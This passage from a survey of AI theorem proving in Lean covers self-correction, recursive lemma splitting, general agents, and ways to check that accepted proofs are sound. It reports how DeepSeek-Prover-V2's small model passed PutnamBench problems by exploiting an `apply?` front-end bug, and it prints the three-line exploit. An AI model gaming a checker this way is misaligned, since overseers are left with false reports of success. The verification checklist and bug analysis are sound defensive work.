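With 32 attempts, self-correction raised the score from 88.1% to 90.4%, a gain of five or six problems. It also used more computing. An attempt with two corrections produces three proofs, so 32 attempts can produce 96, and 128 uncorrected attempts scored about the same as 32 with self-correction. A comparison by length is more favorable to self-correction, because an attempt and its corrections had a combined limit of 40,000 tokens, compared with 30,000 for an uncorrected attempt.

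A longer run gives stronger evidence for correction. With up to five revisions and 128,000 tokens per attempt, the model solved 92.7% of the problems in 32 attempts, using at most 192 proofs per problem. That is slightly more than the 92.2% it solved in 8,192 attempts without correction. On PutnamBench, with 32 attempts per problem, self-correction raised the number of solved problems from 43 to 57 out of 644. With self-correction and 184 attempts, the model solved 86.

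The content of Lean's error messages helps the model, beyond the benefit of having another try. When Lin and colleagues kept the extra rounds but removed the messages from the prompt, the score fell clearly. Removing the model's earlier reasoning lowered it only a little.

### OProver's repeated retraining

*OProver* describes a loop that collects new repairs each time the model improves. The prompt contains the theorem, the latest failed attempt, Lean's message, and a few verified proofs of similar theorems from a searchable memory. It leaves out older attempts to keep the prompt short. One round of training goes as follows:

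1. The current model works through a pool of theorems and revises its failed proofs.
2. The verified proofs go into the OProofs collection and the searchable memory.
3. The model is fine-tuned on the repairs from successful runs.
4. Theorems that the model proved in some runs but not in others go into reinforcement learning.

Of 1.07 million recorded runs, 164,000 needed at least one repair, and those runs yielded 280,000 training examples. A run that succeeds on the third try gives two examples. In the first, the model learns to write the second attempt, which still failed but led to a proof that worked. The program drops revisions that change fewer than three tokens.

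The share of miniF2F test problems solved with 32 attempts rose in every round:

| Model | Before the loop | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OProver-8B | 79.5% | 86.2% | 87.0% | 91.8% |
| OProver-32B | 84.7% | 88.1% | 93.3% | – |

So the loop hadn't stalled when it ended. But these figures don't show how much the repairs contributed, because each round also added reinforcement learning and a larger memory. A comparison run that retrained only on finished proofs would have helped, but the paper doesn't include one.

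Its test of feedback is more informative. The next table gives results for the 32-billion-parameter model. In the first column, the model wrote 32 proofs per problem without receiving error messages. In the second, it wrote eight, some of which could be repairs. In the last, it made 32 attempts and could revise each one several times.

| Benchmark | 32 proofs, no feedback | 8 proofs, with feedback | 32 attempts, each with repairs |
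|---|---|---|---|
| miniF2F | 88.4% | 87.5% | 93.3% |
| ProverBench | 52.0% | 51.3% | 58.2% |
| ProofNet | 25.8% | 25.6% | 33.2% |
| MathOlympiadBench | 16.5% | 15.5% | 22.8% |
| PutnamBench | 7.0% | 6.4% | 11.3% |

The middle column shows that with feedback, the model needed only about a quarter as many proofs for nearly the same score. This comparison still somewhat overstates the benefit of feedback, because the eight-proof scores use whichever mix of new attempts and repairs worked best on each benchmark, and repair prompts are longer. The paper instead compares the first column with the last to conclude that feedback is the main source of the gains, which is weaker evidence because the full version also wrote many more proofs. Without the retrieved proofs, the no-feedback scores fell by another 0.5 to 1.7 points.

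With a total of 256 proofs per problem, chains of up to 16 rounds did best on four of the five benchmarks. The exception was PutnamBench, where chains of 8 rounds solved 11.3% of the problems and chains of 16 rounds solved 10.7%. A plausible reason is that a very hard problem often needs a new idea, while repairs tend to keep the old one.

### Splitting a theorem again and again

Repair is less useful when one step of the plan is itself a hard theorem. The original DSP split each theorem only once, so a single stubborn gap was enough to sink a sketch. *Recursive splitting* treats such a gap as a new theorem and writes a sketch for it too. For example, the gap about xy = 81 that DSP+ had trouble with could be split like this:

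```
theorem factor_81 (x y : ℕ) (h : x * y = 81) :
    x = 1 ∨ x = 3 ∨ x = 9 ∨ x = 27 ∨ x = 81 := by
  have hdvd : x ∣ 81 := by
    sorry
  have hle : x ≤ 81 := by
    sorry
  sorry
```

The first claim, that x divides 81, follows directly from the definition of divisibility. The second holds because a divisor of a positive number can't be larger than the number. That leaves 82 values of x, which a tactic can check one by one. If any of these steps remained unproved, it would get its own sketch.

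Varambally, Voice and colleagues (2025), in *HILBERT*, combine a general-purpose model, the *reasoner*, with a specialized prover. Their system, Hilbert, works as follows:

1. The prover makes four attempts at the theorem.
2. If they all fail, the reasoner looks up useful theorems in Mathlib, writes an informal proof and turns it into a sketch.
3. The reasoner rewrites each gap as a separate theorem, and Lean checks that together they imply the original one.
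4. The prover makes four attempts at each of these subgoals.
5. The reasoner judges whether each remaining subgoal is true. If one is false or badly stated, the reasoner goes back and corrects the sketch.
6. If the subgoal seems true, the reasoner tries to write a short proof of it, using Lean's error messages.
7. Any subgoal that is still open goes back to step 2 as a new theorem, up to five levels deep.

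The prover goes first because it is cheaper to run, and a valid proof also settles whether the subgoal is true.

With Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as the reasoner and Goedel-Prover-V2-32B as the prover, Hilbert solved 99.2% of the miniF2F test problems and 462 of 660 PutnamBench problems. The miniF2F problems that needed splitting took an average of 548 calls to the reasoner and 391 to the prover, and the highest total for a single problem was about 11,300. Varambally and colleagues report a gain of 24.6 points on miniF2F over the prover alone, but they gave the prover only four attempts. With 8,192 attempts, the prover alone solves 92.2%, which reduces Hilbert's gain to about 7 points, or 17 problems.

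Hilbert solved 462 PutnamBench problems with Gemini as its reasoner, but only 88 with gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. The prover, which was the same in both runs, had solved 86 by itself with self-correction. Most of the 462 solutions must therefore have depended on Gemini's stronger plans and short proofs.

Two levels of splitting were enough for 98.4% of miniF2F problems, and three were enough for 98.7%. Looking up theorems in Mathlib raised the final score from 97.9% to 99.2% and cut the reasoner's token use from 4.0 million to 2.3 million per problem, partly because the reasoner produced fewer nonexistent theorem names.

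In *Solving Formal Math Problems by Decomposition and Iterative Reflection*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2025) present Delta Prover, which uses Gemini 2.5 Pro instead of a specialized prover to write the plan, the sketch and all the proofs. If some subgoals remain unproved, Gemini receives a list of them and writes a new sketch of the whole theorem, whereas Hilbert splits the unproved subgoals further. Zhou's team also extended Lean's syntax so that a program can extract the subgoals and join the finished proofs.

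Delta Prover solved 95.9% of the miniF2F test problems with up to 16,384 calls to Gemini per problem. Gemini solved 49.1% with the same number of independent attempts. Because the model and the maximum number of calls were the same, the comparison shows that a general model of that time could do far better than its single attempts suggested.

Repair by itself accounted for part of the gain. With a fixed limit of 1,024 calls, Zhou and colleagues generally solved more problems when they used the calls for longer chains of repairs instead of new attempts. But 1,024 calls with repair failed to prove a problem from the 2019 International Mathematical Olympiad, which asks for all functions f on the integers that satisfy f(2a) + 2f(b) = f(f(a + b)). When Gemini split the problem into 83 subgoals, each took about four calls, or about 330 in total. The team picked this problem because earlier provers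 had failed on it, so the result doesn't show how often splitting takes fewer calls.

### Keeping proved lemmas in a pool

When a proof fails, the intermediate claims inside it are usually lost, even those with correct proofs. Chen, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Seed-Prover*, trained a model at ByteDance to write such claims as separate lemmas before the main theorem. Lean checks each lemma by itself, and the successful ones go into a pool that later attempts can draw on. The system, also called Seed-Prover, has three settings:

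- *Light:* The model makes 8 to 16 attempts and revises each one up to 8 to 16 times, which takes an hour or two.
- *Medium:* The model also works separately on the difficult lemmas that come up along the way, with up to 64 proofs for each.
- *Heavy:* The model first proposes about 5,000 conjectures about the problem and tries to prove or disprove each of them.

In the heavy setting, given a problem about an unknown function f, the model might conjecture that f is increasing or that it never takes the same value twice. DSP needs a plan for the whole proof before it can start, but here the model can collect facts before it is clear which ones the proof will need. After a few days, the pool contains several thousand lemmas. A program ranks them and passes the best few hundred to the medium setting. The lemmas hardest to prove often turned out to be crucial.

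The light setting solved 201 of 657 PutnamBench problems, and the medium setting solved 331. This increase doesn't isolate the benefit of working on lemmas, since the medium setting used far more computing. Seed-Prover also solved 99.6% of the miniF2F test problems. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, ByteDance's systems solved four of the six problems by the deadline, including one solved by a separate geometry program. Seed-Prover solved a fifth problem after the deadline.

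*Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025) presents a successor that can use tools. The model can search Mathlib, run a Python program to test an idea with numbers, or have Lean check a single lemma. Verified lemmas stay available, so the model doesn't have to write them out again. During reinforcement learning, the success rate on the training problems rose from about 50% to nearly 90%, while the number of tool calls per attempt fell from about 15 to 10.

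This model solved 359 of 660 PutnamBench problems by itself. In the full system, a second model writes an informal proof and a third turns it into a sketch. The prover then tries to prove or disprove each lemma in the sketch. If the prover disproves a lemma, the sketch model revises the sketch. If the prover can neither prove nor disprove it, the system splits the lemma further. The full system solved 580 problems, or 87.9%.

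ByteDance trained the sketch model by rewarding a sketch only if Lean accepts it with the gaps left open, it has at least three lemmas, and language models judge the lemmas to be true and the split to be useful. DeepSeek-Prover-V2's sketch for the 1992 Olympiad problem would probably not have earned this reward, because its last subgoal was nearly the whole problem.

A large pool of lemmas takes up a lot of space in a prompt. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* therefore shows the model only the statements of proved lemmas, without their proofs, which makes room for projects with thousands of lines.

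### AlphaProof and training on a single problem

Repair and splitting don't change the model while it works on a problem, but Google DeepMind's AlphaProof can keep training. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes the system. Its main training used reinforcement learning on machine-translated statements, about 80 million of them according to Nature Asia (2025). For the hardest problems, it then uses *test-time reinforcement learning*, in which it generates millions of variants of the problem and learns from those.

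For 10a ≤ 28a² + 1, useful variants might include these:

- 2a ≤ a² + 1, which is easier
- 10a ≤ 25a² + 1, which is slightly stronger than the original
- ka ≤ (k²/4)a² + 1 for every real number k, which is more general

The first is true because (a − 1)² is never negative. A model that learns this trick can prove the second using (a − 1/5)², and the original follows easily. For a hard problem, the variants can help the model get from proofs it can already write to the one it needs. STP also trains on problems it generates, but it aims to improve the prover in general. AlphaProof's extra training is for one problem, so it has to start over for the next.

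Google DeepMind (2024) announced that AlphaProof and the geometry system AlphaGeometry 2 together solved four of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, the standard of a silver medalist. We can't tell from the medal result how much the variants helped. Experiments by Bailey's team provide some indirect evidence that variants help, because training on variants from a fixed problem-writer beat ordinary reinforcement learning.

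Test-time training takes a lot of compute. The table compares results on PutnamBench. All the budgets except Goedel-Prover-V2's come from *Seed-Prover 1.5*. The H20 is an Nvidia GPU, and TPUs are Google's AI chips.

| System | Solved | Budget per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Goedel-Prover-V2-32B | 86 of 644 | 184 attempts with self-correction |
| Seed-Prover, medium | 331 of 657 | 18 days on one H20 |
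| AlphaProof | 56.1% | about 500 days on one TPU |
| Hilbert | 462 of 660 | about 1,840 attempts on average |
| Seed-Prover 1.5 | 580 of 660 | 10 days on one H20 |

These units have no exact conversion, but Seed-Prover 1.5 solved many more problems than AlphaProof, apparently with much less compute, so training on variants of each problem is not the only way to solve hard ones.

### Specialized provers and general models with tools

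Specialized training is very effective when a model has to write whole proofs without help from Lean. *OProver* reports that, with 32 attempts per problem, the general-purpose model DeepSeek-V3.2 (671 billion parameters) solved 77.9% of miniF2F and 5.8% of PutnamBench, while Kimi-K2.5, another general-purpose model (about a trillion parameters), solved 76.6% and 1.2%. Without feedback or retrieved proofs, the 8-billion-parameter OProver solved 86.2% of miniF2F, well ahead of both, and 4.1% of PutnamBench, behind DeepSeek-V3.2.

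But people now rarely use general models this way. A coding agent such as Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex can run Lean and respond to the errors, so it has the repair loop that specialized provers need training or extra software to get. In *The Three Horsemen*, Patel (2025) gave such agents PutnamBench problems with little more than an instruction to replace the `sorry` with a valid proof. The best setup produced 213 proofs, compared with the 86 problems Goedel-Prover-V2 had solved earlier that year.

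Patel also tried adding Lean-specific tools, written Lean advice, and an informal proof as a hint, but they made very little difference, perhaps partly because the agents often ignored them. Claude consulted the written advice on only about 10% of the problems and hardly used the extra tools. The results suggest that simple agents were already good in late 2025. But they come from notes on unfinished experiments, and some comparisons used only 50 problems, so a modest benefit from the additions could easily have gone unnoticed.

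The strongest result for general models is from October 2026. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) describes EasyProver, which uses Anthropic's Fable 5 without further training. It proved 669 of 672 PutnamBench problems and all six problems from the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. The model may have seen solutions to the PutnamBench problems, which have been public for years, but this is much less likely for the Olympiad problems.

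EasyProver is a complex agent, however. The main agent can start helpers to prove a lemma or try another approach, and those helpers can start more. The hardest proofs took more than 300 helpers. Each helper works in a separate context and can return just the finished lemma, so its failed attempts don't take up space in the main agent's prompt. This is also recursive splitting, but the model decides when to split, while Hilbert follows a fixed sequence of steps.

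Ganguly and colleagues also tested EasyProver on 2,000 statements about computer programs, and it proved 52.7% of them within 30 minutes each. They generate some false statements on purpose, so the highest possible score may be well below 100%. Even so, proofs about real programs seem to be harder for EasyProver than contest problems.

The other evidence comes from people who use these models in their own research. Liehr and colleagues write in their November 2026 guide that when they began formalizing their papers in February and March, they had to design special workflows and connect extra tools, which is "now largely unnecessary". They give a basic set of prompts that they say can formalize any self-contained paper under 150 pages, as long as everything else it relies on is in Mathlib. They still explain how to improve the workflow with reusable instructions, so some extra setup is evidently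 still useful.

Their experience is good evidence of what mathematicians need today, but it comes from a different task. A paper already contains an informal proof, so the model mainly has to translate it and fill in details. On a contest problem, the model also has to find the proof. The guide doesn't report success rates, so readers can't tell how often the simple approach fails.

The evidence favors general models for anyone who wants the best results and can pay for them. Hilbert depended more on its general model than on its prover, and EasyProver has no specialized prover. But "without further training" means only that Ganguly's team didn't train the model. Anthropic may well have trained Fable 5 on many formal proofs, perhaps with methods like the ones in this section. EasyProver's score therefore shows that users no longer need to train a prover themselves, but it provides little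 evidence about whether training on formal proofs still matters.

Specialized models still have the advantage of being small. OProver-8B can run on a single GPU, and with repairs it solves 91.8% of miniF2F. A small prover could also prove the easy lemmas for a general model, as in Hilbert, where calls to the larger model account for most of the cost. A comparison at equal cost would be needed to tell whether this still saves money with the general models of late 2026.

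## Checking that an accepted proof proves the intended theorem

Benchmark scores count the proofs that a checker accepted. An accepted proof can still fail to establish the theorem that people had in mind, for any of four reasons:

- *A gap or an extra axiom.* The proof relies on `sorry` or on an added assumption, and the program that reads Lean's output misses it.
- *A wrong statement.* The formal statement differs in meaning from the original problem.
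- *Contradictory assumptions.* The assumptions can't all be true, so the proof is valid but worthless.
- *A fault in the checker.* Lean accepts a proof that breaks the rules of its own logic.

The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives an example of a wrong statement in the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). It looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ if n is at least 3. But Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. So Lean accepts this "refutation":

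```
theorem fermat_is_false :
    ¬ ∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n := by
  intro h
  exact h 0 0 0 3 (by norm_num) (by norm_num)
```

The proof is correct, but the real theorem is about positive numbers, and the formal version lacks that assumption.

Contradictory assumptions can come from a single typing error. Here three different positive integers add up to 5, and the task is to show that their product is 6:

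```
theorem product_is_six (a b c : ℕ) (ha : 0 < a)
    (hab : a < b) (hbc : b < c) (hsum : a + b + c = 5) :
    a * b * c = 6 := by
  exfalso
  omega
```

The sum should have been 6, which makes the numbers 1, 2 and 3. No three such numbers add up to 5. The tactic `exfalso` changes the goal to finding a contradiction in the assumptions, and `omega`, an automatic procedure for whole-number arithmetic, finds one. Because the assumptions contradict each other, the same two tactics would also prove false claims, such as that the product is 100.

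### The `apply?` proofs

The first paper on DeepSeek-Prover-V2, from April 2025, reported that the 7B model had unexpectedly solved 13 PutnamBench problems that the 671B model had not, raising the total from 49 to 62. The small model did this while writing Lean code without reasoning first. It solved 23 problems that way and 11 when it reasoned first, although reasoning had helped the large model a great deal. Ren and colleagues presented this as a skill that the small model had discovered through reinforcement learning. They noted that it often used `Cardinal.toNat`, a function that turns the size of a set into a natural number, while the large model did not.

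The paper's appendix includes two of these proofs. A day after the release, in a discussion of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 on Zulip, the Lean community's chat forum, a reader pointed out that both proofs used the tactic `apply?` and otherwise proved almost nothing. This tactic searches the library for theorems that might prove the goal and prints suggestions. If no suggestion finishes the proof, `apply?` closes the goal with a hidden `sorry` so that a person can keep working on the rest of the file.

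Lean normally warns that such a proof uses `sorry`. A former member of the DeepSeek team said that the checking program for the previous version had relied on these warnings and that the new one probably did too. But in Lean 4.9.0, the version DeepSeek used, the warning could disappear. Thomas Zhu, who took part in the discussion, reduced the bug to three lines:

```
theorem f : False := by
  have := Type*
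  apply?
```

`False` has no proof, yet Lean 4.9.0 processed this file without reporting an error. Lean arranges types in levels, and `Type*` leaves the level unspecified. The unspecified level should have caused an error message, but the failed `apply?` suppressed both that message and the warning about `sorry`. Lean then left the theorem out of its list of proved results, so the kernel never checked it. `Cardinal.toNat` also leaves a level unspecified, which probably explains why the 7B model used it so often.

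The bug was in Lean's front end, the part that reads a file and reports errors. It affected versions up to 4.12.0, so a newer version would have reported the gaps.

### What DeepSeek withdrew and why 49 became 47

For a while it was unclear whether any of DeepSeek's results were sound. InfoQ's *DeepSeek Launches Prover-V2 Open-Source LLM for Formal Math Proofs* quoted Elliot Glazer, lead mathematician at the research group Epoch AI, who wrote that the discussion suggested the PutnamBench proofs "are nonsense". This was fair for the two proofs in the appendix but turned out to be wrong about the large model's proofs.

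Lean users first tested the 439 miniF2F proofs that DeepSeek had released. Only one contained `apply?`, and it was for a validation problem. One user ran all 439 through SafeVerify, a tool that compares each proof with a reference statement, and only the proof with `apply?` failed. The score of 88.9% on the test problems was therefore unaffected.

DeepSeek had not published its PutnamBench proofs, so the team sent the large model's 49 proofs to George Tsoukalas, who maintains the benchmark. All 49 passed SafeVerify. Tsoukalas then compared the formal statements with the original problems and found mistakes in two statements that made them much easier to prove than intended. With those statements corrected, the count fell to 47 of 657, a drop unrelated to `apply?`.

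In a revised version, Ren and colleagues acknowledged that the 7B model had used the bug to pass several PutnamBench problems, so the new "skill" was a way around the checker. It is unclear how many of the 13 extra solutions depended on the bug, but the total of 62 is no longer credible. The team also removed the faulty miniF2F proof from its released files, and the count for one group of validation problems fell from 18 to 17.

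The revised paper still states that the large model's output does not contain the trick. One Zulip user took the missing validation proof as evidence that the large model had used it too, but the small prover may have written that proof. DeepSeek had collected most of the validation proofs during training, when the small prover was also writing proofs.

The revision also includes a case in which a problem's assumptions could not all be true. The problem came from CombiBench, a benchmark of 100 combinatorics problems, and DeepSeek's model proved the statement from the contradiction.

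### Why a leak is worse in training than in testing

If a checker accepts bad proofs only in the final test, the score is too high, but anyone who has kept the proofs can recheck them and correct the score. If it accepts them during training, the model learns to write more of them. Suppose a problem is too hard for the model, and the checker accepts only one of its 32 attempts, a bad proof that uses `apply?`. GRPO strongly reinforces a lone success, so more of the model's next attempts will use `apply?`.

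The trick is most useful on hard problems, where real proofs are rare, and it also works on false statements. Expert iteration would add the bad proof to the training examples, and the next model would learn from it directly. Kripner and Straka avoided this by fixing NanoProof's checker.

A commenter on Rute's *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List* (2025) expects every model trained with reinforcement learning to behave this way, because an exploit earns the same reward as a correct proof. The commenter advises labs to use the safest possible check during training, even if it is slower, because otherwise they would discover the problem only after using up their computing budget.

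Other users wondered why DeepSeek's models hadn't used `apply?` everywhere, since it could "solve" anything. Someone suggested that the models hadn't been trained for long enough. Another likely reason is that the trick needs both `apply?` and an open type level, and a model rarely writes the two together by chance.

### The checks, in order

The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* separates honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which mislead the reader or exploit bugs. It puts unreviewed AI-written proofs in the malicious group. For honest everyday work, the blue check marks that appear next to a proved theorem are enough. An AI-written proof needs a longer procedure:

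1. *Ban gaps.* Reject any file that contains `sorry` or a tactic that can insert it, such as `apply?`, and any file that produces an error.
2. *Print the axioms.* The command `#print axioms` should list at most `propext`, `Classical.choice` and `Quot.sound`, the three standard axioms that Mathlib uses. If `sorryAx` appears, the proof has a gap. If Lean replies that the theorem doesn't exist, the proof has failed too.
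3. *Recheck the proof with an independent tool.* The program `lean4checker` runs Lean's kernel again on the compiled proof. Other people have written separate kernels, such as nanoda, which are unlikely to have all the same bugs.
4. *Compare the statement with a trusted copy.* SafeVerify takes a reference file that contains the statement with `sorry` as its proof, and checks that the submitted file proves exactly that statement.
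5. *Have a person read the statement and its definitions.* The trusted copy may itself be wrong, as it was for two PutnamBench problems.

Rute went through several of these checks to see which would have caught the `apply?` proofs:

| Check | Result for the `apply?` proofs |
|---|---|
| Compile the file | Missed, because Lean printed no error |
| Print the axioms | Caught, because Lean reports that the theorem doesn't exist |
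| `lean4checker` alone | Missed, because the compiled file doesn't contain the theorem |
| Compare with a reference statement | Caught, because the theorem is missing |

So `lean4checker`, which Rute calls the gold standard in general, would have missed this bug. Printing the axioms can also fail. While investigating `apply?`, Zhu found that Lean 4.19.0 could report no axioms for a theorem whose proof was only `sorry`. Lean still printed an error when it read that file, so a program that checked for errors would have caught the missing proof.

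Comparing the submitted theorem's statement with the reference matters most when a model can write other code in the same file, because that code can change what the statement means. One Zulip user redefined the notation `Real.sqrt` to mean "leave the number unchanged" and then proved that 2 = √2. The proof was valid for the new meaning and used no axioms, but SafeVerify rejected it because the submitted theorem no longer matched the one in the reference file.

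People disagree about whether to allow the tactic `native_decide`, which proves a claim by running compiled code. This is fast, but it makes the proof depend on Lean's compiler as well as its kernel, so the tactic adds an axiom beyond Lean's three standard ones.

Even a proof with blue check marks can be invalid. Ilunga's *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (September 2026) showed them next to a short, nonsensical proof of the theorem. A bug in a function for cutting up text caused this, and the bug affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1.

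Since version 4.35.0, Lean has had a single command for the third step, `lake check`. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), explains that it exports a whole project and rechecks it inside a sandbox, an isolated environment where faulty or hostile code can do little damage. With the option `--paranoid`, it also runs four other kernels. This makes rechecking much more convenient, but a valid proof of the wrong statement still passes.

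### Errors in benchmark statements

Rute reports that miniF2F, ProofNet, CombiBench and DeepSeek's own ProverBench were all released with errors in their formal statements. Common causes include subtraction of natural numbers, division by zero, the case n = 0 and assumptions that readers take for granted. For example, "Let x and y be two numbers" often means two different numbers.

These errors can raise or lower a score. No sound prover can prove a false statement, so false statements lower the highest possible score. If the eight faulty statements that Cao and colleagues found in the miniF2F test set are all unprovable, the best possible result on that version is 236 out of 244, or 96.7%. Vacuous statements, whose assumptions contradict each other, raise the score because they are often easy to prove. Rute suspects that false statements are more common than vacuous ones in miniF2F, so a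 team could improve its result just by switching to a corrected edition.

Several corrected editions of miniF2F exist, each with different repairs. When Rute wrote about them in May 2025, most of the leading results used an edition from the Numina project that still had many false and vacuous statements. The company Harmonic had a cleaner edition, apparently because it had privately written a formal proof for every problem, but it had also moved problems between the validation and test sets. Another user soon combined Harmonic's statements with the original split.

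Joseph Myers argued in the Zulip discussion that a few false statements hardly affect a result of 49 out of 657, but become significant when provers solve 80% or 90% of a benchmark. From experience, Myers considered an error rate of 10% fairly good for a benchmark whose creators hadn't formally proved all the problems. Writing those proofs is the most thorough test because it exposes false statements and often vacuous ones, but it takes far more work than writing the statements.

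### An audit of released proofs

Outsiders can run these checks only if a team publishes its proofs. *ProofGate*, a 2026 audit by Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu, examined what three teams had released for miniF2F. The audit's program inspects the axioms of each proof, searches for banned tactics, looks for counterexamples to the statement and scores how well the formal statement matches the informal one.

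| Release | Proofs | No gaps, compiler trusted | Only the standard axioms |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 438 | 438 | 438 |
| Kimina-Prover-72B | 197 | 197 | 186 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | 0 | – | – |

The 11 Kimina proofs that failed the stricter test are exactly the ones that use `native_decide`. The Goedel-Prover-V2 files contained only the benchmark statements, with `sorry` in place of the proofs. Nobody can confirm the model's reported scores from those files, but this doesn't show that the scores are wrong.

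The result for DeepSeek is reassuring, but the audit took place after the correction. The original release had 439 miniF2F proofs and the audited one has 438, presumably because the team had already removed the `apply?` proof. The audit also didn't cover the PutnamBench proofs, where the small model had used the bug most.

Methods for checking that a formal statement matches its original problem are less established. ProofGate's score flagged 15.2% of DeepSeek's miniF2F test items as misaligned, which is within 1.2 percentage points of the rate that human experts found in an earlier project, ReForm. But the score comes from a model that measures how similar two texts are, and a statement that lacks a crucial assumption can still get a high score. The agreement with ReForm is only in the overall rate, so it doesn't show that ProofGate flagged the right statements.

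### The Lean kernel bug of July 2026

The kernel can also have bugs. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean proof that the Collatz conjecture is false. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive integer and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you will always reach 1. The proof contained no `sorry`, and Lean's kernel accepted it, but it was invalid. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of `False`. According to de Moura's *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026), the Lean team had a fix an hour after Gopinathan's report.

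The bug concerned *nested inductive types*. An inductive type is defined by listing the ways to build its elements. A tree, for example, can consist of a label and a list of smaller trees, and this definition is nested because trees appear inside another type, the list. For such a definition, the kernel generates a helper type. If the outer type had a parameter that its elements never used, the helper type omitted that parameter, and the kernel never checked the expression supplied for it. An ill-formed expression there could lead to a proof of `False`.

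Lean's front end catches such expressions, so the bug could be triggered only by *metaprogramming*, code that builds a definition and sends it straight to the kernel. Proofs written with ordinary tactics go through the front end, so the bug gives little reason to doubt Mathlib or the benchmark scores. It was more worrying for large AI-written projects that nobody had read, because they could contain metaprogramming that triggers the bug.

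The false Collatz proof also passed an outdated version of nanoda, the main independent kernel, through a different bug that nanoda's developer had fixed a week earlier. De Moura concludes that independent checking still works, since the false proof needed two separate bugs, but that users have to keep both kernels up to date.

Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, is more skeptical. Lean uses a lot of memory to store a proof term for every theorem so that other programs can check it, and Paulson knew of no case where an independent checker had caught an error that a kernel had missed. He compares this to towing a spare car that breaks down along with the first one. Two days later, de Moura reported that an OpenAI cybersecurity system had helped find several more bugs in Lean's kernel and that nanoda had caught all of them. This is good evidence for having a second kernel, although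 the bugs came from a deliberate search and not from someone's claimed theorem.

The bug was in the program and did not affect Lean's underlying logic. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) discusses why mathematicians can trust that logic. Hales proved the Kepler conjecture about the densest way to stack spheres, and formalizing the proof later took about 20 years of human work. Hales most values the consistency and reliability of mathematics, which formal proof supports by checking every step down to the foundations.

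Lean's logic is a form of type theory, while most mathematicians are used to set theory. Hales finds some reassurance in a 1997 result by Benjamin Werner, who showed how to translate set theory into a logic of this kind. Werner also translated a version of that logic back into set theory with extra axioms about very large infinite sets, so a contradiction in that version would give a contradiction in the extended set theory. The argument supports Lean's design but can't rule out mistakes in the code.

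A newer kernel, con-leche, addresses the risk of bugs in the kernel's code. Claude models wrote it in Lean under the supervision of Joachim Breitner. They also wrote a formal proof that its algorithm can't accept a proof of `False` if set theory with the necessary axioms is consistent. Con-leche can check all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds. The remaining risk is mainly in the compiler and other software that runs it, so Lean also includes a version written in Rust. The argument is somewhat circular because Lean's official kernel checked the consistency proof, but a bug in the official kernel would matter only if it affected that proof.

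In November 2026, mathematicians used con-leche to check the AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Breitner (2026) writes in *Riemann con leche* that some people had begun to worry that AI agents might exploit a bug in Lean instead of writing a real proof. Breitner had not seen an agent do this without being told to look for bugs. The `apply?` proofs are close to a counterexample, since nobody asked DeepSeek's model for them, but they used a bug in the front end and probably resulted from training against a checker that accepted some invalid proofs.

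### Buzzard's tests for AI-written mathematics

Benchmark problems usually come with a formal statement written in advance. In AI-written research, the same system often writes the statement, the definitions and the proof, so there may be no trusted statement to compare with. Buzzard proposes four questions to ask before accepting such a theorem on the strength of Lean's check. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* summarizes them as whether the code states the claimed theorem, whether it compiles, whether it uses only the stated axioms, and whether a second kernel also accepts the proof.

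Checking the statement alone can rule out many proofs. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and Buzzard counts 290 theorems that came with Lean code. For about 38 of them, the code doesn't state the main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed otherwise. Buzzard has no reason to expect the other theorems to fail the tests, but for many of them nobody has yet run all four.

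A theorem's statement is hard to read when Mathlib lacks the definitions it uses. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library. They include the definitions of the 26 *sporadic groups*, the exceptions that fit into no regular family. Buzzard hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked these definitions carefully.

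Buzzard considers the existence of the proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. If the definition of one sporadic group were wrong, the real group would probably be missing from the list, so the theorem would be false and have no proof. But this argument doesn't cover every mistake. If a definition were too broad, the list would include too much and the theorem would become easier to prove.

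Compiling the code can also be difficult. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which has 13 million lines of Lean, his own machine quickly ran out of memory. He could compile the proof only after Anthropic gave him access to a computer with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. He also ran the code in a sandbox, since AI-written code could in principle delete files.

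A theorem can pass all of these tests while the proof in the accompanying paper remains unchecked. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, argue that this happened with OpenAI's result on the equations of fluid flow, because the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the written one. The mismatch is no reason to doubt the theorem, which still has a valid formal proof, but a mathematician who wants to reuse the written argument has to check it separately. Bastounis and colleagues also show that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. This is a worst-case result, so it has little bearing on how often a model misreads an ordinary paper.

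## How to read the reported success rates

When PutnamBench came out in July 2024, the provers in its first tests together solved one of its 640 problems in Lean. By August 2026 a single system had solved all 672 problems in the enlarged benchmark, and provers had solved nearly all of miniF2F a year earlier. Individual scores are much harder to interpret than this overall progress, because teams used very different amounts of computing, worked on different versions of the problems, and sometimes combined results from several runs.

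### miniF2F

These are the main steps on the 244 test problems:

| Year | System | Edition | Attempts per problem | Score |
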